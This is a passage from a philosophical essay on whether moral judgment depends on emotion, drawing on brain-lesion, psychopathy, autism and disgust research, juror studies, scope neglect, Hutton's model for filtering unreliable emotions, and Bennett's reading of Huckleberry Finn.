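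It is also not clear that the patients simply lack emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, which looks like too much emotion. Koenigs and colleagues explain that the damage dulls concern for others but leaves patients irritable when they are frustrated themselves. If so, the study is evidence about concern for others, not about emotion in general. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) provide some support for the link between emotion and rejecting the sacrifices in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*. Their patients, who had damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, were more emotionally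 aroused than the comparison group and approved of the sacrifices less often.

Later work also found differences outside the dilemmas. Suppose a woman stirs what she thinks is arsenic into a colleague's coffee, but it is only sugar. Many people condemn her even though nobody is harmed. *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) reports that ventromedial patients judge failed murder attempts abnormally. A review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, explains that they judge mainly by the outcome and neglect the person's intention. The review suggests that they have trouble considering anything remote from what is in front of them, including other people's intentions. That is a problem with thinking as much as with feeling, though it is also possible that a failed poisoning doesn't horrify them.

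### Damage in early childhood

If emotions matter mainly for learning, brain damage early in life should have worse effects than damage in adulthood. Neurologists have described two young adults who had suffered brain injuries before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a brain tumour from the other. Both scored normally on intelligence tests and grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings. Yet both lied, stole and sometimes attacked people, without apparent remorse. When they reasoned about moral dilemmas, they thought mostly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. Patients injured as adults don't show this limitation when they discuss such dilemmas in a laboratory.

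Two people are too few to establish much, but a later study supports the same conclusion. Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and their colleagues tested people who had damaged the region in childhood or adolescence (University of Iowa, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*, 2014). These patients were more willing than any other group to do self-serving things such as lying on a CV or harming an annoying boss, and those injured before the age of five were the most willing. Healthy people and patients injured as adults rarely accepted such acts. But the early-injured patients answered much like everyone else when a lie would save other people from physical harm. The researchers infer that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but have trouble weighing it against their own interests.

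This is the best clinical evidence that people need emotions to become competent moral judges. It is weaker evidence that they need emotions to have moral concepts, since people who see the point of lying to protect someone presumably have some grasp of morality. These participants, too, reported what they would do rather than what they thought was wrong.

May accepts that emotions may be necessary for normal moral development. Small children can't attend to everything or follow complicated arguments, and feelings direct their attention to what matters, such as the tears of a child whose toy they have just grabbed. He thinks adults who have learned to reason about what matters no longer depend on feelings in the same way.

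Hume could welcome the concession, because he thought our first idea of vice comes from feeling. But how we learn a concept doesn't determine what it is about. Many children learn to count on their fingers, but arithmetic isn't about fingers. A rationalist can say that guilt and pity help children notice reasons that exist independently of those feelings.

### Psychopathy

Psychopaths seem to offer a larger test of the same idea. Psychologists use the term for people who are callous, manipulative and impulsive and feel little guilt, and usually diagnose them with Robert Hare's checklist. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared them to colour-blind people, who can repeat other people's colour words without knowing what they are missing. If he was right, psychopaths should misunderstand morality.

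In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this with a distinction that children draw from about the age of four. Most children think that hitting a classmate is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is less serious, and fine with the teacher's permission. As May reports, the imprisoned psychopaths in Blair's study didn't separate the two kinds of rule. Oddly, they treated conventions as moral rules, just as serious and just as independent of authority. They may not have understood the difference, or, as prisoners, they may have wanted to show that they took every rule seriously.

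Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed that incentive. They told 109 offenders that the community regards exactly half of the listed acts as moral violations and asked them to sort the list, so calling everything a moral wrong would no longer help. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

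In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) objects that knowing the proportion makes the task easier. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the offenders' answers, and he thinks an intelligent person can learn how others use the word "moral" without grasping what they mean by it. Offenders who scored higher on the emotional component of psychopathy also did worse. These are fair points, but it is hard to think of a sorting test that would satisfy him, since anyone clever enough could pass it by imitation. Even if Mary sorted the list perfectly, Prinz could say that she had only learned how others use the word.

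Failing the test may not show much either. May describes a study by Daniel Kelly and colleagues in which most participants thought it very bad to train soldiers by physical abuse, but only if government policy forbade it. These participants treated a moral wrong as dependent on authority, yet nobody concludes that they lack moral concepts.

Other researchers have used sacrificial dilemmas, or questionnaires about the reasons people give for their moral decisions. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined 23 such studies, with 4,376 participants in total, in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016). The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that even this small average may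 be too high. Marshall and colleagues also counted utilitarian answers to the dilemmas as signs of a deficit, so a committed utilitarian would have seemed morally impaired.

Larsen argues that these results refute only an exaggerated theory. Psychopaths feel less fear than other people, for example, but they do feel some. If their emotions are only partly reduced, we should expect only partial differences in their moral judgments. This is sensible, but a theory that predicts small differences is easy to confirm unless it also predicts where they will be. Cardinale and Marsh (2015) come closer to predicting this in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*. Psychopaths respond weakly to other people's fear, and in three studies psychopathy affected judgments about frightening people but hardly affected judgments about injuring them. Total psychopathy scores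 may also hide opposing effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes a group of offenders whose total scores were unrelated to their moral decisions, although separate components of psychopathy were related to them.

Even where psychopaths do judge differently, their emotions may not be the reason. May points out that they also reason badly about their own interests. They are easily distracted, overrate themselves and learn little from punishment. In one of Hare's cases, a burglar beat up an old man who had surprised him, then lay down for a rest and slept until the police woke him. May thinks such rational failings mainly explain any abnormality in psychopaths' moral judgments. However, he counts their difficulty in recognising sad and fearful faces among these failings, and a sentimentalist would expect the same difficulty in someone who doesn't share other people's feelings.

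Maaike Cima and her colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that they know right from wrong but don't care. This conclusion may be too simple. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which some participants said whether they found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

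If even one psychopath sincerely judges that theft is wrong and is not moved at all, Hume's premise that moral judgments motivate us by themselves is false. Prinz would deny that the judgment is sincere, because he thinks that believing an act is wrong includes a disposition to feel bad about it. That reply is consistent, but it means no unfeeling person could count as evidence against his view.

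### Autism and concern for reasons

Many researchers once described autism as a lack of empathy, which made it an obvious test for the view that morality depends on sympathy. In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared autistic people with psychopaths. She thought both groups had trouble with empathy, yet many autistic people are highly conscientious. They want to treat others properly, and may work out by explicit reasoning what other people pick up without effort. Kennett concluded that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths indifferent to morality. On her Kantian explanation, autistic people can care about acting on good reasons, whereas psychopaths care little about reasons even when their own future depends on them.

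Suppose Martin, who is autistic, starts discussing the holiday rota with a colleague whose father has just died. He doesn't notice that she is upset. When someone tells him, he thinks about what he did, apologises and resolves to ask people how they are before raising such things. On Kennett's account, Martin's concern to act on good reasons makes up for what he missed. But Kennett also thinks, as May notes, that severe autism may limit moral judgment by making it hard to understand other people's projects and attachments.

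One objection to this reading of Martin's case is that he may well have been sorry, and his concern for reasons may itself be a feeling. The philosopher Victoria McGeer has argued similarly that the moral seriousness of some autistic people comes partly from a passionate need for order. Kennett can answer that caring about reasons is different from having a passion that happens to favour them. Hume would call caring about reasons a calm passion, and it is hard to see how anything Martin did could show whether he or Kennett is right.

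Others have asked whether autistic people treat moral rules as moral or simply follow them as rules. Some evidence supports Kennett. In a study that May cites, Blair found that autistic children without severe impairments distinguished moral rules from conventions.

The more serious difficulty is the premise that autistic people lack empathy. Psychologists now usually distinguish recognising what someone feels from responding to it with feeling. Autistic people do worse on average at recognition, but the findings on emotional response are mixed, and many autistic people are distressed by another person's suffering once they are aware of it. Some of the differences seem to come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that is common among autistic people but not part of autism. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, adds that non-autistic people are also poor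 at reading autistic people.

So autism shows that someone can be a good moral agent without being quick to read other people's feelings. That is a problem for any theory that says moral judgment must start from that kind of sympathy. But autistic people generally do care about others, so autism doesn't show that someone can be a good moral agent without such concern. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has even used the contrast between autism and psychopathy to support sentimentalism, arguing that psychopaths have more difficulty with both concern and moral judgment.

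### Unconscious inference and the step to a verdict

None of this explains how people without unusual emotions arrive at their moral judgments. May thinks they mostly reach them by inference, often too fast to notice. They work out what someone meant to do, what harm resulted and how far that person was responsible for it, and on that basis classify the act as wrong. He compares this to how a native speaker hears at once that a sentence is ungrammatical but may be unable to state the rule.

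May's evidence comes mainly from experiments in which people judge short stories that differ in one detail. They condemn a woman much less for poisoning a colleague if she mistook the poison for sugar. They think it worse to kill an enemy than to let him die. To a smaller extent, they also think it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. People can't always identify the details that affected their answers, which is why he thinks much of the reasoning is unconscious. He adds that the same patterns appear in stories about damaged property, which often arouse little or no emotion.

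These experiments are good evidence that moral judgments respond to complicated facts, which a simple flash of disgust could hardly do. But Hume also thought that much reasoning comes before the verdict. Kauppinen replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people may first infer the non-moral facts, consciously or not, and then respond with an emotion. The emotion would still be needed to get from the facts, such as that a woman meant to kill a man and he died, to the judgment that she did wrong.

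May answers that someone can reason in accordance with a rule of logic without having any belief about the rule, and might in the same way be disposed to infer that an act is wrong from the fact that it was an intentional harm. But if Ben moves directly from the uneaten lunch and the unpaid work to the thought that the neighbour wronged J., we can't tell from the stories whether an unstated rule or his indignation led him to it, because the stories change the facts but not whatever leads people from facts to verdicts.

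Kauppinen also argues that sentimentalists can explain why we condemn the sorts of thing that make us angry anyway, and that also anger apes, while rationalists have to regard this as a coincidence. But it needn't be a coincidence, because these things are bad for both apes and people. Being attacked or robbed is bad for an ape, so natural selection would have favored apes that resented it. It is also bad for a person, which is a reason to judge it wrong.

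A better test would remove the feeling and leave the facts unchanged. Experiments that disgust people with a bad smell don't do this, since they add an irrelevant feeling. The patients whom Koenigs and colleagues studied come closest, and in the easy cases they reached the normal verdict with much reduced emotion. For particular judgments by adults, this favours May. Kauppinen could still say that the patients were drawing on sentiments they had formed before the injury, much as he explains his own unemotional reaction to the footbridge case by sentiments he had formed earlier. That is possible, but then emotion would be essential for forming those sentiments rather than for making the judgment itself.

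### Taking moral beliefs on another's word

Even if people can judge without feeling, they may be missing something. Philosophers have explored this by asking what is wrong with taking a moral belief on someone else's word. The British philosopher Alison Hills describes a woman, Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to wonder whether she should. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend she has good reason to trust. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Many people find this strange, though they wouldn't if Eleanor had asked her friend when the last train home leaves.

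Perhaps Eleanor doesn't know that eating meat is wrong partly because it is hard to tell who is reliable about morality and people as sensible as her friend disagree, but this can't be the whole explanation. Children learn much of their morality by being told. An adult going through a bitter divorce may do well to let a fair-minded friend tell her what she owes her husband. If the friend knows, it seems the listener can come to know too, whatever she feels. An epistemic sentimentalist needn't object, since one person can pass on to another what she learned through her emotions.

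Hills thinks that Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. To understand this, she would need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, both here and in similar cases. Without that understanding, she has to ring her friend if someone offers her oysters. Hills thinks that moral understanding matters because it helps us to act well reliably, justify ourselves to others and do the right thing for the right reasons.

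This list of abilities doesn't include feeling, so the psychologist who feels nothing about J.'s neighbour could in principle have all of them. The philosopher Laura Callahan thinks that moral understanding also includes feeling and being motivated in ways that fit the reasons. Suppose Eleanor's friend does explain at length how farm animals suffer. Eleanor can repeat the argument to her dinner guests and apply it correctly to oysters and leather, but she feels nothing when she watches film of a slaughterhouse. On Hills's account, Eleanor understands why eating meat is wrong, but Callahan would consider her understanding incomplete.

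Callahan's view is attractive because we make similar judgments about other things, such as humor. Someone who could explain every joke and predict which new ones would get a laugh, but who was never amused, would seem not to get jokes. But the view can seem too demanding. A doctor after a long night in an emergency department may feel nothing for her next patient and still understand perfectly well why his pain matters. Callahan could say that the doctor is only tired and would normally feel something. That explanation doesn't apply to Eleanor, but a rationalist can say that she lacks compassion, which makes her a worse person even though her understanding is complete.

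One way to decide between these descriptions is to ask whether an unfeeling person would make mistakes that feeling prevents. If Eleanor always gave the right reasons and weighed each correctly, it would be hard to say what she had failed to grasp. But people with blunted emotions do seem to give some reasons less weight than other people do. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can usually state the rule against murder, yet they tend to overlook a would-be murderer's intention when the victim survives.

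## How emotions distort judgment and whether the errors can be filtered

Blunted feelings can make people overlook reasons, but ordinary feelings mislead people too, in at least three ways. A magistrate with a hangover may be hard on everyone who appears before her that morning, though the error will probably pass by evening. A man who grew up among people who despised Roma families may feel the same unwarranted suspicion every time one moves in nearby. Someone who reads that a flood has killed 5,000 people is right to be sad, but may feel no worse than if it had killed 500. Waiting a day may help the magistrate, but it won't correct the other two errors.

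### Disgust and other passing moods

Psychologists have often tested the influence of irrelevant feelings by disgusting people and then asking them to judge something else. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read an innocuous word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories, including one about a congressman who took bribes and one about a man who ate his dead dog, and rated how wrong each act was. They judged the same act more harshly when the story contained their word. Schnall and colleagues (2008) got a similar result by releasing a foul smell near the participants.

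These effects looked substantial. Researchers usually report them as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. The smell's effect was 0.75 among 120 people, and the effects in the two hypnosis experiments were 0.53 among 45 people and 0.25 among 63.

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished, and found an average *d* of 0.11. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 14 points, which is typical for these stories, that is a difference of about a point and a half. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for studies that researchers had probably run but never published, the average fell to −0.01. Such corrections depend on assumptions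 about what is missing, so we shouldn't treat −0.01 as a measurement. Landy and Goodwin also give a reason to think that even 0.11 is too high, which is that participants seated at a filthy desk may feel angry at the experimenter as well as disgusted, and the anger may be what makes them judge more harshly.

Only foul smells and tastes stood out in the meta-analysis, with an average *d* of 0.37 across eight results. The largest of these came from an experiment in which 54 people judged Wheatley and Haidt's stories after drinking something bitter, sweet or neutral. The bitter drink made their judgments much harsher, with a *d* above 1. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 samples. Participants rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, but their average wrongness ratings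 were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. One analysis found that the bitter drink made people harsher than water did, but no harsher than punch did, so disgust is unlikely to be the explanation.

The evidence about smell is inconsistent. Two later experiments that Landy and Goodwin include, with 58 and 54 people, found effects of *d* = 0.10 and *d* = −0.04. David Johnson and his colleagues tested about three times as many people as Schnall had, and also failed to reproduce another of her findings, that people judge more leniently if they wash their hands after watching a disgusting film.

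Disgust might still make innocent acts seem wrong. Landy and Goodwin found an effect of *d* = 0.21 for such acts, but from only 13 experiments, and a later study found no such effect (*Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*). *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) calls the wider debate unresolved, partly because of problems with how researchers manipulate disgust and moral judgments. Even so, the claim that a passing smell or taste makes people judge others much more harshly has largely failed. If an effect remains, it is probably too small to notice in any one person.

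This weakens the case for sentimentalists who relied on these experiments, which Landy and Goodwin describe as arguably the best evidence that emotion drives moral judgment. It also weakens one reason to distrust emotions, since it suggests that irrelevant disgust seldom changes a verdict. It leaves open whether feelings shape moral views more slowly. The lecture notes *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?* compare this possibility to how people learn about moving objects. Years of watching things fall and collide may shape our beliefs about how objects move, even if briefly altering what we see would hardly change what we say about a particular case. Similarly, a child who feels bad whenever she hurts someone may gradually conclude that hurting people is wrong, and her conclusion won't depend on whether she feels sick when a psychologist asks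 her about it.

Removing a relevant feeling may also have more effect than adding an irrelevant one. SPSP's *Moral Offense or Stomachache?* describes research in which people took ginger, which settles the stomach, before judging various acts. The ginger affected their judgments of acts that violate the purity of one's own body, such as close contact with corpses or faeces. This is closer to the test needed in the dispute between May and Kauppinen, because the nausea came from thinking about the act itself. But it concerns a narrow class of acts that doesn't include ones like the neighbour's treatment of J.

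### Reactions that are biased every time

People who are more easily disgusted tend to make stricter moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results covering 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and harsh moral judgment, so disgust sensitivity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the judgments. The link is much better established than the effect of a bad smell, but it doesn't show that disgust causes the strictness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice more things to be disgusted by, since body odour and dog mess usually mean that somebody has broken a social rule. The link isn't specific to disgust or morality either. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that easily disgusted people are also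 more extreme when they judge competence or beauty.

A correlation also doesn't show that the strict people are mistaken. To call a reaction biased, we need some view of what a correct one would be. Hutton, a philosopher who defends emotions as a source of moral knowledge, gives the example of someone from a homophobic society who feels indignant when two men show affection in public. We can call this a bias only because we think the men are doing nothing wrong. A study could establish how common the indignation is and where it comes from, but not that it is misplaced.

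Trials offer a clearer case, because people can often agree on which factual judgments should not depend on feelings about the defendant. Phalen, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, asked 2,041 American adults to act as jurors in one of three civil cases. In one, a widow sued a doctor who had failed to diagnose her husband's torn aorta. Participants read the evidence and the lawyers' arguments, which took 23 minutes on average, and then gave a verdict. Afterwards they reported how much resentment, outrage and disgust they felt towards the defendant, and how far they agreed with evidence that was not about the defendant's behaviour, such as the claim that the widow had lost at least 20 years with her husband.

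People who felt more hostile to the defendant were more inclined to accept the plaintiff's evidence, even on these points, and less inclined to accept the defence's. Each one-unit increase on the scale of hostile feeling was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of finding the defendant liable and, among those who did, with damages about 14% higher. Anger may well bias how jurors read the evidence, but the verdict may also produce the anger, since Phalen and colleagues didn't manipulate anyone's feelings and asked about them only after the verdict. A juror who has just decided that a doctor let a man die has good reason to be angry with the doctor, and may then remember the rest of the case in a way that suits the decision.

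The study measured hostility but not sympathy, for which Phalen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment. In it, people became more likely to find a defendant innocent after learning, for example, that a drunk driver had killed her brother. That experiment is better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers supplied the information that aroused the sympathy.

The civil-trial study also tested a remedy that American courts use. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to watch a video in which a judge asked whether they could put aside any biases and apply the law. Only 11 people said they couldn't. Among those who said they could, the connection between hostile feelings and how they read the evidence was no weaker than among people who didn't see the video, so asking people whether they are biased evidently does little good if they can't tell.

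### Feelings and numbers

In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity for hungry children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect, and charities that show donors a photograph of a single child seem to rely on it.

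Later studies found a smaller effect. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between reading about an identified victim and helping. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to reproduce Small's result with about 1,000 people and found no difference, although their donations were hypothetical and Small's were real. Even so, their participants offered about as much for one girl as for millions of people, which suggests that they weren't responding to the number of victims.

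This is the scope neglect that worried Yudkowsky, and the evidence for it is stronger. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88. Critics pointed out that the survey also described the losses as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so a sensible reader might have thought all three were small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed many surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that people usually offered more when more was at stake. Still, the amounts people offer often grow far more slowly than the numbers.

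An experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich suggests that feelings are partly responsible for scope neglect. They asked students how much they would give to save either one panda or four. When a dot stood for each panda, students offered much more for four. When they saw pictures of cute pandas, they offered about the same for four as for one. A single picture was apparently enough to arouse the whole feeling. But the amount someone offers isn't a moral judgment. She might offer $80 in every case because that is what she can spare, and still say without hesitation that losing 200,000 birds is worse than losing 2,000. Scope neglect is a serious fault if we use the strength of a feeling to measure how bad something is, but it does much less harm if we use the feeling to learn that the deaths are bad and then count them.

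### Hutton's solution

Even if moods matter less than psychologists once thought, few people would say that their moral emotions are always fitting. Critics of epistemic sentimentalism have turned this into an argument that emotions can't give us moral knowledge:

1. A habit of forming beliefs gives us knowledge only if it is reliable, meaning that enough of the beliefs it produces are true.
2. People's moral emotions are often unfitting.
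3. So anyone who believes whatever their emotions present to them will form many false beliefs.
4. So they don't gain knowledge in this way.

Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, calls this the unreliability problem. He accepts the argument but denies that it defeats sentimentalism, because nobody has to believe everything their emotions present. He imagines two women whose eyes are right 99% of the time by day but only half the time at night, and who see equally many things in each. One believes whatever she sees, and 74.5% of her beliefs are true. The other believes only what she sees by day, and 99% of her beliefs are true, though her eyesight is no better. Hutton needs only some signs that an emotion is likely to be unreliable, as darkness is for sight, and the comparison between emotion and perception doesn't have to hold in other respects.

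Hutton thinks several signs can warn Ben that his anger may be unreliable. Ben might feel embarrassed about how angry he is with J.'s neighbour, or have a nagging doubt about whether the man really did anything wrong. He might notice that he has been irritable since he woke up and can't say why, or that he is irritable only because of the whine of a lawnmower next door. (If people had been cheating him all week, his suspicious mood would make sense, and Hutton wouldn't treat it as a warning.) His anger might also conflict with his other beliefs, for instance if he once let a friend repair his roof, gave nothing in return and still thinks that was fine. Other people's reactions can also be a sign, such as a puzzled look from Ben's wife when he complains about the neighbour. When Ben notices such a sign, he should withhold judgment. These signs are all undercutting defeaters, though a conflicting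 belief or a friend's disagreement may also suggest that the emotion is mistaken.

Hutton uses a simple model to show how much it could help to form no belief when we feel uneasy about an emotion. Amina has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 are fitting and 200 are not. She feels uneasy about 160 of the unfitting ones and 40 of the fitting ones, and forms no belief in those cases. She forms beliefs from the other 800 emotions, and 760 of those beliefs, or 95%, are true. If she had formed a belief from every emotion, only 80% would have been true.

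Hutton says that Amina's unease is no more reliable than her other emotions, since each is wrong one time in five. This is true in the sense that 40 of her 200 uneasy feelings are misplaced. But the comparison makes the assumption look more modest than it is. She is uneasy about 80% of her unfitting emotions and only 5% of her fitting ones, so the warning is 16 times likelier to accompany an unfitting emotion. If we count her lack of unease as a sign that an emotion is fitting, her unease tells her the right thing in 920 cases out of 1,000, whereas her emotions are right in 800. People may have warnings this good, but Hutton gives no evidence that they do. The benefit is much smaller if the warnings are weaker:

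| Unfitting emotions that cause unease | Fitting emotions that cause unease | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share of beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| 40% | 10% | 720 | 120 | about 86% |
| 20% | 20% | 640 | 160 | 80% |

In the middle row, about one in seven of Amina's moral beliefs is false, even though her unease seems a fairly good warning. It is still four times as likely when an emotion is unfitting as when it is fitting. In the bottom row, her unease is equally likely either way, so she gives up 200 beliefs for no gain in accuracy.

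Because each warning is weak, Hutton proposes combining several, which he compares to stacking slices of Swiss cheese until no hole goes all the way through. He supposes that Amina also feels doubt, which accompanies 160 unfitting emotions and 40 fitting ones, though not exactly the same ones as her unease. Together, unease and doubt catch 192 of the 200 unfitting emotions and only 48 of the 800 fitting ones. Of her remaining 760 beliefs, 752 (98.9%) are true.

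The comparison is a good one, but the result depends on whether the two warnings miss the same mistakes. In Hutton's example they miss mistakes independently, since doubt catches 80% of unfitting emotions whether or not unease missed them. If Amina's doubts missed exactly the mistakes that her unease missed, adding them would remove no false beliefs. We might expect considerable overlap, because someone who isn't embarrassed by a prejudice probably doesn't doubt it either.

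The evidence about distorted emotions also suggests that the method works best where people need it least. Hutton cites research on foul smells, annoying noises and hangovers to show that moods make emotions unreliable, though he describes all such evidence as provisional. If irrelevant disgust hardly affects moral judgments, noticing that you feel queasy won't improve them much. The mock jurors show a different weakness, because an angry juror ought to notice when her anger conflicts with the facts, but she won't find a conflict if the anger has already influenced what she takes the facts to be. Almost all the jurors who heard the judge's question also thought they could set their biases aside.

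Scope neglect is an even harder problem for Hutton's method, because the error is in what people fail to feel. Suppose Amina is outraged when her boss insults a colleague but feels nothing about the cleaners, whom he has underpaid for years. She can withhold judgment about the insult if she has doubts, but she has no emotion about the wages to examine. Filtering can remove her false beliefs, but it can't supply the true ones she lacks. Hutton can answer that he set out only to show that beliefs based on emotion can be knowledge, and that a witness who sees only half of an accident may still know what she saw. This is fair, but a person who relied on filtered emotions alone could be right about nearly everything she condemned and still overlook most of the wrongs around her.

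### When the warning signs are corrupt too

In the cases so far, the warning signs have been at worst uninformative, but a bad upbringing can make them misleading. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim is fitting, but he is ashamed of it, doubts it, and finds that it conflicts with his beliefs about other people's property. Everyone he grew up with would be appalled by it. By all these signs, Huck ought to discount his sympathy. Meanwhile, a slave owner outraged at Jim's escape feels no unease, because his outrage agrees with his beliefs and his neighbours share it.

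We can put this case into Hutton's model too. Someone might have 500 fitting emotions and 500 unfitting ones, and feel uneasy about 20% of the fitting ones but only 5% of the unfitting ones. If he trusted all of these emotions, half of his resulting beliefs would be true. If he withheld judgment whenever he felt uneasy, he would keep 400 true beliefs and 475 false ones, so the share of true beliefs would fall to about 46%.

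Hutton accepts that people whose emotions are badly enough misaligned can't gain moral knowledge from them, however attentive they are. He also describes how someone whose emotions are less misaligned could improve. Her moderately accurate beliefs help her discount some unfitting emotions, which improves her beliefs and helps her discount more. But he notes that this works only if, from the start, her beliefs conflict with her unfitting emotions more often than with her fitting ones. Otherwise, the same process could gradually remove whatever sympathy she had.

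On Hutton's theory, a person can have moral knowledge without being able to show that her emotions and warning signs are good enough. This is reasonable as an account of knowledge, but someone who worries about her upbringing wants to know whether she is more like Amina or the slave owner. Feeling no unease about her convictions doesn't help her decide, since the slave owner could feel none either.

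Talking to other people may help. Hutton calculates that if you and a friend each have an independent 95% chance of noticing a warning sign about an unfitting emotion, you will both miss only one sign in 400. Two slave owners' chances are not independent, but those of a slave owner and someone who had escaped from slavery might be. Huemer's advice to distrust intuitions peculiar to one's own culture has a similar advantage, because a person can follow it without feeling any unease. But consulting outsiders doesn't settle who should change their mind when they disagree, and the slave owner may discount the fugitive's anger as a sign of ingratitude.

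Hutcheson raised a general version of this problem when he asked whether reason must first certify the moral sense. His comparison with eyesight suggests a similar remedy, since we detect faulty sight by comparing how things look to someone with how they look to other people, or to the same person when he is well.

Hutcheson also imagined two people with opposite moral senses, one approving of kindness and the other of malice. Each would think the other's sense was perverted. A rational observer with no moral sense could work out that the first person was likely to be happier, and might think that a reason to prefer that person's moral sense. But according to Hutcheson, the observer could not discover by reasoning that it was morally better. His theory therefore implies that when we condemn the malicious person's moral sense, we are relying on our own, which many readers will find hard to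 accept.

Hutcheson wasn't much troubled by this, because he believed that God had given people a moral sense that approves of kindness. He explained cruel customs largely by false beliefs about what benefits or harms people, and by concern that extends only to one's own group. That explanation fits some slave owners. A planter's son who believes that enslaved people don't mind being separated from their children could change his mind when he hears a mother describe it, and his pity would then lead him to condemn it. Reason would have corrected a factual error, as Hume thought it could, and the moral sense would not have needed independent justification. But many slave owners heard those mothers at the auctions and felt little. Hutcheson can say that their moral sense was faulty, but we rely on our own moral sense to judge that. A rationalist would add that the slave owners overlooked a reason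 they could have recognised without first learning to feel pity.

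## Whether deliberation does any better

Some slave owners may have overlooked a reason, but Huckleberry Finn thought of many reasons, all of which favoured betraying his friend. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the story as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck and Jim are on a raft near the place where Jim will be legally free when Huck realises that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck. Jim then says that he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or steal the children if necessary, and Huck is horrified on behalf of the children's owner, whom he has never met. He resolves to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather". But as Huck sets off, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck's resolve weakens. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask whether the man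 on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth and can't.

Huck has arguments for turning Jim in, about property and what he owes Miss Watson. He has only a feeling to set against them, and he regards it as cowardice. It never occurs to him that nobody can own a person. He concludes that he will never learn to do right, and decides to do whatever is easiest from then on.

Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler spoke of what it meant to see a thousand corpses lying together, and praised his men for having gone through with it and "remained decent fellows". He thought losing their pity would turn them into brutes, so he wanted them to feel it and kill anyway. He told his doctor that the killing would be a great burden to him, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which the doctor attributed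 to inner conflict.

Both men sincerely accepted a terrible principle, and both would have done better to follow their sympathy. Their cases show that conscientious reasoning can lead someone further astray than a feeling he can't defend. Himmler overcame his sympathy on principle, which suggests that overcoming a feeling on principle isn't admirable in itself.

But these cases don't show that sympathy is generally the better guide. Bennett describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gave in to sympathy, the child would go without treatment. Bennett also thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, although a soldier's pity at what he saw might have made him a pacifist. We trust Huck's sympathy and not the mother's because we already have views about slavery and medicine.

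Huck did not deliberate very far either. He reasoned competently from a premise that everyone around him accepted, but he didn't ask how Miss Watson could have come to own a man. A rationalist can say he needed to deliberate more. That may be true of Huck, but John C. Calhoun, a US senator who had studied at Yale, thought about slavery for decades and only produced more arguments for it.

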